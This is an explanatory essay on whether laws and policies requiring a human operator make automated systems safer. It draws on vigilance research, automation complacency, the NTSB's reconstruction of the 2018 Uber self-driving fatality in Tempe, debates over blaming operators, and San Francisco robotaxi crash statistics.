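# Does requiring a human in the operator seat make autonomous systems safer?

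## What operator-presence rules ask of the person in the seat

An operator-presence rule is a law, permit condition or company policy that lets an automated system run only while a named person is present or on watch. Such rules turn up in fields that otherwise have little in common:

- Regulators usually require developers who test self-driving cars on public roads to put a human supervisor in each one, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes. This is the safety driver, a trained employee in the driver's seat who takes over when the system errs.
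- A small commercial drone in the United States normally flies only while a certificated remote pilot, or an observer working with that pilot, keeps it in sight.
- The US Army keeps a crew at the console of its Patriot air-defence missiles, even in the mode in which the computer can engage targets by itself.
- European Union rules oblige investment firms to have staff monitor their trading algorithms in real time.
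- Article 14 of the EU's AI Act demands that natural persons oversee high-risk AI systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note. The usual name for this duty is human oversight.

Operator-presence rules are all based on the idea that machines make mistakes and a person on the spot can correct them, but the person's job differs from field to field. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces today's "human in the loop" to several older traditions, among them aviation, where the human is there to prevent unintended harm, and autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions. Someone authorising an action can often take time to decide, but someone preventing harm has to act before the machine causes it. Most of the difficulties below concern preventing harm.

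The standard terms for road vehicles come from SAE International, an engineering body that sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. Level 1 automates either steering or speed. Level 2, driver assistance, automates both, and the human must supervise at all times. At Level 3 the system drives unsupervised in set conditions, but the human must respond when prompted to take over. Level 4, driverless operation, does all the driving within set conditions and needs no human to supervise from the vehicle. Level 5 would do the same anywhere. A takeover is the moment a person resumes control, whether or not the car prompted it.

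The levels describe a vehicle's design, which can be confusing during testing. A prototype robotaxi is a Level 4 design, but a safety driver sitting in it has to supervise it as they would a Level 2 system. Some companies instead use a safety monitor, who rides in the vehicle with full, limited or no driving controls, or a remote operator, who watches, advises or controls the vehicle from elsewhere.

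### Present, attentive, able, authorised

An inspector can check compliance with an operator-presence rule by looking at the seat. It is much harder to see whether the person in it is paying attention, has the means to intervene, and has the authority to do so, and all three are needed for that person to be of any use. A safety driver may be looking at a phone. A safety monitor without a brake pedal may watch the road constantly but have no way to stop the car. A trading supervisor who spots a runaway algorithm may have a working off switch but need a manager's permission to use it.

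*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of control while weakening actual control. It lists time, expertise, evidence, authority and incentives as things a reviewer may lack, and recommends that organisations test for these explicitly instead of treating a nominal human in the loop as proof of oversight. According to Gaube and colleagues, a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have enough control to take it. Giving someone responsibility without agency, they argue, creates only an illusion of control. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an AI agent asks for approval after doing something irreversible, the human is only being notified and can no longer prevent the action.

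### Three possible effects

Most operator-presence rules are officially meant to prevent harm. The best evidence that they do would be a comparison of harm rates for the same system in the same conditions, with and without an operator. The next best is a log of interventions, together with a reconstruction of what would have happened if nobody had stepped in.

A rule requiring a human operator may also shift liability to that person. After an accident, prosecutors, insurers and employers can hold the operator responsible. An operator who is blamed despite having barely controlled the machine becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Evidence of this shift would appear in charges, settlements, disciplinary files and contracts, especially in cases where the operator had no realistic chance to act.

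The person in the seat is also there to reassure the public. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control rooms that still frames much of this debate, gives several reasons why humans would stay in automated systems, including that "the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". Surveys could reveal this effect, and so could permit decisions, if they depend on whether someone is in the seat but the accident record does not. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns of "oversight theatre", in which inspections and documents satisfy a checklist without changing how the system behaves. It also cites empirical work on how a human in the loop can legitimise decisions that nobody really controlled.

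One rule can have all of these effects at once. Reassurance leaves the public better off than fear when there is good reason to trust a test programme, but it does harm when people accept a risk because they believe in a protection that doesn't exist.

### The rescue chain and the time budget

To prevent harm, the person in the seat has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act in time. Because the probabilities of completing each step multiply, a hypothetical safety driver who completes each one 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones succeeded, would complete all four only 41% of the time.

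The takeover also has to fit within the time budget, which *Considering human/machine interactions*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, defines as the time between the onset of an event and the impending crash. The paper cites research showing that 8 to 10 seconds is enough for a driver to take over comfortably. That figure comes from work on cars that prompt the driver to take over. A safety driver often gets no prompt, because the system has not detected its own mistake.

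A car travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres a second), a little under the British motorway limit, is 8 seconds away from a lorry stopped in its lane 240 metres ahead. That is just inside the comfortable range, but the safety driver has much less time to respond if the car fails to brake. If the car normally begins to brake for such obstacles at 150 metres, there is no failure to notice for the first 3 seconds, and a driver who intervened then would interrupt a system that was about to do the right thing. Hard braking on a dry road (7 metres per second squared) takes about 64 metres from this speed, so the brakes must take hold before the car is that close. The car travels from 150 metres to 64 metres away in 2.9 seconds, and in that time the driver has to notice the failure, decide to intervene and get the brakes to take hold.

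A driver who takes 2 seconds to intervene stops about 26 metres short of the lorry, while one who takes 3.5 seconds hits it at nearly 60 km/h. Someone driving without automation could have braked on first seeing the lorry, and would have had almost 6 seconds to start. Supervising can therefore leave a person less time to react than driving does, even if they watch the road throughout.

Bainbridge wrote that manual shutdown of an industrial plant can be good enough when the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, she argued, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded, nobody should build the plant. Such a response, or automatic safeguard, is a limit, brake or shut-off that acts without waiting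 for a person.

### Why watching is hard

Psychologists have studied the first link, noticing, the longest. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more blips on their screens as their watches went on, although they were well trained and had every reason to try. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He was studying vigilance, which *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli.

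Mackworth's Clock Test, published in 1948, was a simplified radar watch. A 6-inch pointer moved round a plain white face, one step every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or in 1% of its movements, and the participant had to report each skip. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them. Shalev recounts in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that detection fell sharply after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, but the break restored it completely.

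Two further variations are relevant to keeping a safety driver alert. In one, participants also waited for a telephone call, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for it made them worse overall, but their performance jumped when the call interrupted them. In the other, a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone, where the experimenters had told participants to expect more signals. Knowing this made no difference to their performance. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of such work, identifies feedback on performance as another of the few things that reduce the decline.

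The size of the drop varies. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that detection in Mackworth's study fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces three curves from different laboratories. One falls from roughly 85 percent of signals detected to 75 percent, and the other two start around 70 percent and end slightly above 50 percent. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Watchers may lose the ability to tell a signal from background, or stop paying attention for stretches. They may also grow reluctant to report anything doubtful, which is a reasonable response to learning that signals are rare. In that last case, a safety driver sees the car drift but assumes, from long experience, that it will correct itself.

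Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, and called monitoring for unlikely abnormalities "humanly impossible". This somewhat overstates the evidence. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also reports experiments with complex displays of 6 to 36 signal sources, in which performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. A road also offers more to look at than the blank clock face in Mackworth's experiments. The half-hour limit is a fair warning about monotonous monitoring, but it doesn't generalize well to other kinds.

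People miss more targets when targets are rare, a separate problem from time on watch. When experimenters cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, a result by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the same effect in radiologists. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in this routine work than six radiologists did when they later read the same 100 cases in one batch. Drivers also notice road hazards less when hazards are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe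 trials* describes the effect as stubborn. A good automated car may go months between dangerous errors, while Mackworth's skips came every 100 seconds on average.

Automation complacency is the decline in a person's watchfulness when a system seldom fails, as when a driver stops checking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, sometimes after looking at that evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found both problems in novices and experts. Complacency arose when other tasks competed for the operator's attention, and simple practice did not cure it. Training and instructions did not prevent bias.

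Newer studies of AI advice give more mixed results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort or when they already liked AI. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. A safety driver is closer to those experts than to a crowd worker, so the bias may be weaker in safety drivers too, though judging a recommendation on a screen is a different task from correcting a vehicle that swerves.

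Even a person who notices in time may no longer be good at the job. Bainbridge observed that manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may now be inexperienced. That operator takes over when something is wrong and the situation calls for more skill than usual. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must act at once has no such preparation. Making people keep a log does not help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the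 ironies remained.

### When the person helps and when the person hurts

A simple model puts these pieces together:

Net benefit = (rate of dangerous system failures × chance the person rescues) − rate of harm the person adds

A dangerous failure here means one that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in. The harm a person adds includes harm from needless emergency braking that causes a rear-end collision, steering mistakes, and ordinary driving errors after a takeover. All the figures in this table are invented.

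| Per million kilometres (invented figures) | Immature system | Mature system |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures | 100 | 1 |
| Chance the person rescues | 90% | 40% |
| Crashes the person prevents | 90 | 0.4 |
| Crashes the person adds | 2 | 0.5 |
| Net benefit (crashes avoided) | +88 | −0.1 |
| Crashes with nobody in the seat | 100 | 1 |
| Crashes with the person in the seat | 12 | 1.1 |

With the immature system, the case for a safety driver is overwhelming. Failures are frequent enough to keep the driver alert and practiced, and a rescue rate of just over 2% would offset the harm the driver adds. With the mature system, the net benefit becomes negative because there are few failures left to rescue, the driver has become worse at rescuing them, and the break-even rate has risen to 50%. But if the mature system's rescue rate were 60% instead of 40%, the net benefit would be +0.1. Knowing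 whether a driver makes a mature system safer therefore requires good data on two quantities that are hard to measure.

Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that a developer must show that its human supervisors are effective against the particular failures its cars produce. The supervisor must be alert and respond in time, manage the failure adequately, and face a pattern of failures that a human can supervise. They expect the risk to be highest in the middle of development, when the system fails too rarely to hold the driver's attention but too often to be safe alone. Suppose engineers cut dangerous failures from 100 to 20, but the share that drivers catch falls from 90% to 40%. Uncaught failures then rise from 10 to 12, so there are more crashes even though the system is five times as reliable. Without a driver,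 all 20 failures would go uncaught.

Bloomfield and colleagues give a second reason for the rescue rate to fall, which would apply even to a driver who never tired. Safety drivers report the errors they catch and engineers fix them, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones that safety drivers find hard to detect or handle. Each error caught in testing may spare every later car the same mistake, but the formula leaves out this benefit. It also ignores severity, so a dented bumper counts the same as a death.

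### The rescues that nobody records

Crashes leave police reports, court files and sometimes a full investigation with video of the operator's face, but prevented crashes mostly leave no record. Accident records therefore include only the cases in which the operator failed, which distorts almost any judgement about operator-presence rules. In the immature system above, the safety driver catches 90 failures and misses 10. Someone who read only the ten resulting crash reports might conclude that safety drivers are useless.

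Test programmes for self-driving cars are a partial exception. California's regulator has required companies to report disengagements, the occasions on which a car left autonomous mode because the system failed or the driver stepped in. But a disengagement is not the same as a prevented crash. A cautious driver who takes over at every doubt will log more disengagements than an inattentive one, whose car will look better as a result. A falling count could therefore mean that the software is making fewer errors or that drivers are paying less attention. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* argues that anyone who uses such data in a safety case must work out how the software, the drivers' ability to supervise it and the other safety systems were changing at the same time.

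Testing the supervisors themselves would provide better evidence. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes measuring whether they detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, their mental load, and whether the system recovers. Few operator-presence rules require any of these measurements. Most of the evidence comes from accidents, company reports and occasional comparisons of supervised and unsupervised systems, with accidents providing the most detail.

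## The 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe, Arizona

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had a working steering wheel and brake pedal but used neither in time.

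This failure of supervision left an unusually complete record. The car logged what its sensors detected and how its software responded, and a camera filmed Vasquez. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained all of this, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash to a fraction of a second.

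### The last six seconds

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90 SUV. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It was going 44 mph in a 45 mph (72 km/h) zone. Herzberg was crossing the road from the left, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
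| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; class: vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging) detects her; class: other, not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Class: vehicle, not moving | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Class alternates several times between vehicle and other | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Class: bicycle, not moving; then a bicycle travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
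| 1.5 | Class: other, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Class: bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer around; suppression of braking begins | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; alert sounds; plan for a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | System disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |
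| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

The sensors worked, but the software failed to predict where Herzberg was going. It estimated an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions each time it changed the object's class. It treated objects classed as "other" as stationary, and vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane as likely to continue along that lane. As a result, it processed a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each standing still or travelling parallel to the car. The software also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's training covered them.

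Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the system detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second, without alerting anyone, while it checked that the hazard was real or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms and the violent manoeuvres they would cause. If the danger remained after that second, the car braked to its limit only if that would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

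Removing the pause would not have prevented the collision. Braking that builds at 5 metres per second cubed takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and the car had only 1.2 seconds left before impact. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that if the system had begun braking immediately, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, or at a little over 20 mph with the quicker build-up that Uber allowed after the crash. Uber had tuned the system for a smooth ride, on the assumption that a person would deal with anything sudden.

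### Who or what could have stopped the car

When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was coming out of a bend under a motorway bridge. Drivers in a bend tend to look along their own lane, so the NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed her at that point. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet away, just as Herzberg entered the lane next to it. From then on, she was within a driver's normal field of view. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight would have stopped the car before it hit her, and concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and respond.

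This deadline looks cautious. At the braking rate police measured on that road, a car going 44 mph stops in about 70 feet, and the SUV was about 120 feet away two seconds before impact. On stopping distance alone, the last chance to brake came about 1.1 seconds before impact. Vasquez looked up at about 1 second, so even an instant reaction would not have stopped the car in time.

It is less certain how visible Herzberg was. In the car's own video she appears only two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at night could see much further than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew somebody would be there, so the test shows that the street lighting was adequate but reveals little about how soon an unsuspecting driver would react.

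Unlike an ordinary driver, an attentive safety driver would also have had to judge whether the car was about to brake by itself. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the system had misclassified something. About 1.5 seconds before impact, the car began to slow slightly because its route turned right at the next junction, and an operator might have mistaken this for a response to Herzberg. Judging whether to intervene would have taken some of the 2 to 4 seconds, but probably not all of it, since a pedestrian walking into the path of a car traveling at 44 mph is one of the clearest reasons to brake.

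Vasquez could respond quickly to an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded one because its self-driving system was disengaging, and she took control within 3 seconds. On Mill Avenue, the car sounded no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

The Volvo's standard factory equipment included a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber had arranged for them to switch off whenever its own system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with them switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

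Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the maximum speed at which the pedestrian function was meant to work. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded more cautiously that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe.

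Uber had technical reasons for switching off Volvo's emergency braking. Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from two computers. After the crash, Uber's engineers moved their radar to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority. When testing resumed nine months later, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on.

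### One operator, rarely checked

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other sat in the passenger seat, logging the system's mistakes on a laptop. According to Wired, the driver was supposed to call out what they saw, such as a cyclist or a stop sign, and the colleague was supposed to confirm that the system had detected it. This gave the driver a reason to keep watching the road and a colleague who would notice if they stopped watching.

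In September and October 2017, Uber replaced the laptop with a dashboard tablet and gave both jobs to the driver. The same staff could now run twice as many cars, and the company told the NTSB that the change let it put more cars on the road. It told Wired that cost was not a factor, though some employees had heard otherwise. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, said that a solo driver would typically test only more mature software, and that his colleagues in training were "very uneasy". Managers were pressing staff to "crush miles", and by the end of the year the fleet was covering 84,000 miles a week.

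Uber banned phone use at the wheel and filmed every operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators using phones; it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Two of those dismissed, including the man who had designed the office poster warning against phone use, told Wired that they would not have picked up their phones if a colleague had been beside them. Nobody can say how common phone use was, because Uber checked mostly when someone had reported a violation and kept records only of the checks that found one.

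Vasquez had never been reported or disciplined, and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of her before the crash. She had completed the loop 73 times with the car driving. On her last trip, she looked down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue one lap earlier. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

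Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to complain that car operators seemed poorly trained and were damaging vehicles nearly every other day. He urged them to bring back the second operator and shrink the fleet.

Arizona's rules gave Uber little reason to do either. An executive order of 1 March 2018 required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the car met federal safety standards and could stop safely on its own if its driving system failed. Companies testing with a person in the car only had to follow ordinary traffic law, so Uber filed nothing. The state accepted a person in the seat as a substitute for evidence about the car, and it required no evidence about that person.

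### The NTSB's verdict and recommendations

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

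The NTSB does not assign legal fault, so its "probable cause" is not a finding of guilt. Bruce Landsberg, its vice chairman, added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable" and not an accident. He pointed out that Uber's managers had relaxed just as their operator had, removing the second person and leaving the cameras unwatched because the cars were doing well.

Its six recommendations concerned institutions and left operators' duties alone:

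- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, should make test companies submit a safety self-assessment, which was then voluntary, and should evaluate each one, including the plan for keeping operators attentive. These were two separate recommendations.
- Arizona should require an application that sets out how the company will manage crashes and inattentive operators, and should have a group of experts review it before granting a permit. These were also two recommendations.
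- The association of state motor vehicle administrators should urge other states to do the same.
- Uber should finish building a formal safety management system.

By then Uber had returned to two operators per car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It had also lowered its maximum test speed to 25 mph and rewritten the software so that it no longer discarded an object's history. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber made all these changes at once, so there is no way to tell how much the second operator and the attention monitor contributed by themselves.

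### Who answered for the death

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days. Fortune (2018) noted that the settlement avoided a court precedent on who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone. Stanford CIS's *Uber settles self-driving car crash case with victim’s family* reports that Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, was surprised by the speed and wished the terms were public. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing on 26 March, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May.

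The police investigation focused on the driver. In June 2018 Tempe police released a 318-page report alleging that Vasquez had been streaming the television show *The Voice* and had looked down until half a second before the crash (Sperling, 2018, *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu Before Fatal Self-Driving*). The NTSB later estimated that she looked up about one second before the crash. Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the dashboard tablet. The tablet's log shows that she did not touch it in the 19 minutes before the crash, and the streaming service's records show her account playing a programme for the whole trip. The phone was outside the camera's view, so the conclusion that she was watching it rests on those records and on the direction of her gaze.

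The prosecutor for Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber and passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons. Clearing Uber removed the conflict, so she returned the file to Maricopa County and advised it to get an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture eight months after her letter.

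Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

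### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that an operator who had little control over a machine can similarly take the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if nobody intends this. She writes mainly about how the public assigns blame, though she thinks public perceptions influence courts and official reports.

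She built the argument on two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a misleading reading. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, newspapers blamed human error. The control room's design, and weeks of trouble with clogged filters that managers had chosen to tolerate, got much less attention.

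The other was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The stall warning stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered it. The two pilots' controls were not linked, so neither could feel what the other was doing. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion.

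Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known cases in the 1980s because of a software error. Its display indicated that no dose had been delivered, so some technicians gave another. The manufacturer was blamed. Elish attributes this partly to the overdoses becoming public only after months of investigation, and partly to the technicians having no way to know that anything was wrong. She suggests that moral crumple zones form quickly, after a public disaster in which the operator seemingly had a chance to act.

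The early response to the Tempe crash fits that pattern. Within days, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver could face charges. Elish was writing before the final NTSB report and before any charge. She asked whether the safety driver's role was reasonable, given how badly people take over from automation at the last moment.

But Vasquez differs from the operators in the two original cases, who were paying attention and trying to save the situation while their instruments misled them. She had a clear view of the road and full control of the car, because touching the brake would have disengaged the system. She failed to notice the danger, and the immediate reason was that she was looking elsewhere. Her case is not a moral crumple zone if the term requires an operator with little control.

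The evidence supports a narrower claim than Elish's, that criminal responsibility moved to the operator while most of the financial cost stayed with the company. Vasquez was at fault, and hers was the only criminal conviction, although the NTSB had identified serious failures by Uber and by the state. Uber paid a settlement and lost its Arizona test programme. Federal investigators also described the software's errors in detail, and Uber had to rewrite it, whereas Elish's account would predict that the technology would appear faultless.

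### The case for holding the operator responsible

Vasquez's whole job was to watch the road. She had completed three weeks of training, which included practice with jaywalking dummies on a closed course, and she knew the rule about phones. Arizona law forbids watching video while driving, and few people would object to prosecuting an ordinary driver who killed a pedestrian while doing so. A safety driver arguably has a stronger duty, because other road users have not agreed to share the street with an experimental machine and depend on her to keep the risk tolerable. Operators also have less reason to do their job well if they escape responsibility whenever it is dull.

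Automation complacency is also a weaker excuse here than it first appears, because it explains why a person's attention drifts after dozens of uneventful laps better than it explains why someone starts a television programme before setting off and leaves it running. The NTSB describes the operator's behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as "a typical effect of automation complacency", without quite reconciling the two. They are most likely connected because a driver who trusted the car less would not dare to look away for 26 seconds.

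Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objects that the NTSB contradicted itself by documenting how poorly people supervise automation and then concluding that Vasquez caused the crash. The two findings can both be true. An attentive driver would probably have stopped the car, which is a reason to hold Vasquez responsible. But a company that leaves people alone to watch a mostly reliable machine should expect some of them to be inattentive, and Uber had already caught 18 operators with phones, which is a reason to hold it responsible as well. Vasquez's responsibility does not absolve Uber, and a good case against her does not explain why there was none against the company.

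Awad, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to allocate blame in hypothetical cases where a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine, but when both had, they blamed the machine less. This suggests that the public is inclined to blame the machine less in cases like Tempe, where the software failed to predict Herzberg's path and the driver failed to look.

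The bias seems to depend on a human being there to share the blame. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), participants blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers. If the bias does depend on a human being present, a person in the driver's seat protects the manufacturer's reputation even when that person does nothing for safety. Both studies used short written scenarios, though, and jurors who hear weeks of evidence may judge differently. In the 2025 Benavides verdict, for example, a Florida jury split the blame for a fatal crash between Tesla and the driver. No jury weighed Uber's share of the blame against Vasquez's, because the settlement ended the family's claim and the guilty plea ended the prosecution.

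## Robotaxis with and without a safety driver

California, unlike Arizona in 2018, requires a safety driver at first and lets a company qualify to operate without one. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) describes the three stages of permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) as they stood in 2023. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver on board who supervises constantly. It can then test them with nobody in the driver's seat while people supervise remotely, and after that it can run a commercial service. To carry passengers, it also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing. A pilot permit covers free rides and a deployment permit covers paid ones, and each has one version for cars with a driver and another for cars without.

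This order makes sense if a safety driver is most useful while the system still fails often. It also lets the company build a record of miles, disengagements and crashes that can justify removing the driver. But the record is patchy. Chen and Shladover complain that the state never defined a reportable disengagement precisely enough for companies to report them uniformly. Once a company reaches the commercial stage, it must report crashes to the DMV but not mileage, so the DMV can't calculate a crash rate from its own data. The CPUC does collect mileage from passenger services, but it lets companies redact most of their filings.

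### The San Francisco comparison

Robotaxi companies have driven the same San Francisco streets with and without safety drivers, so the city is an obvious place to look for the driver's effect. The two companies running driverless cars there were Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, and Cruise, a General Motors company. Chen and Shladover combined filings to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the California Public Utilities Commission and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to calculate crash rates for driving within the city, excluding freeways.

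| Type of driving | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Share with injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber trips with human drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 | 24.0% |
| Automated cars with safety drivers, four companies, 2020–2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 | 15.9% |
| Driverless Waymo, pilot permit, 2022–2023 | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 | 0% |
| Driverless Cruise, pilot permit, 2022–2023 | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 | 0% |
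| Driverless Cruise, deployment permit, 2022–2023 | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 | 11.8% |

Any difference between the supervised row and the driverless rows is partly a difference in software, so the data don't show that Waymo's cars did fine without a safety driver or that Cruise's badly needed one. The supervised row combines four companies whose software was at different stages, and it covers earlier years than the driverless rows. Companies also choose when to take the driver out, presumably once they think the software is good enough.

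The driverless mileage is also small. Fourteen crashes in a million miles is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 8 to 24 crashes per million miles. Chance can't explain Cruise's much higher rate, but the other problems might explain some of it.

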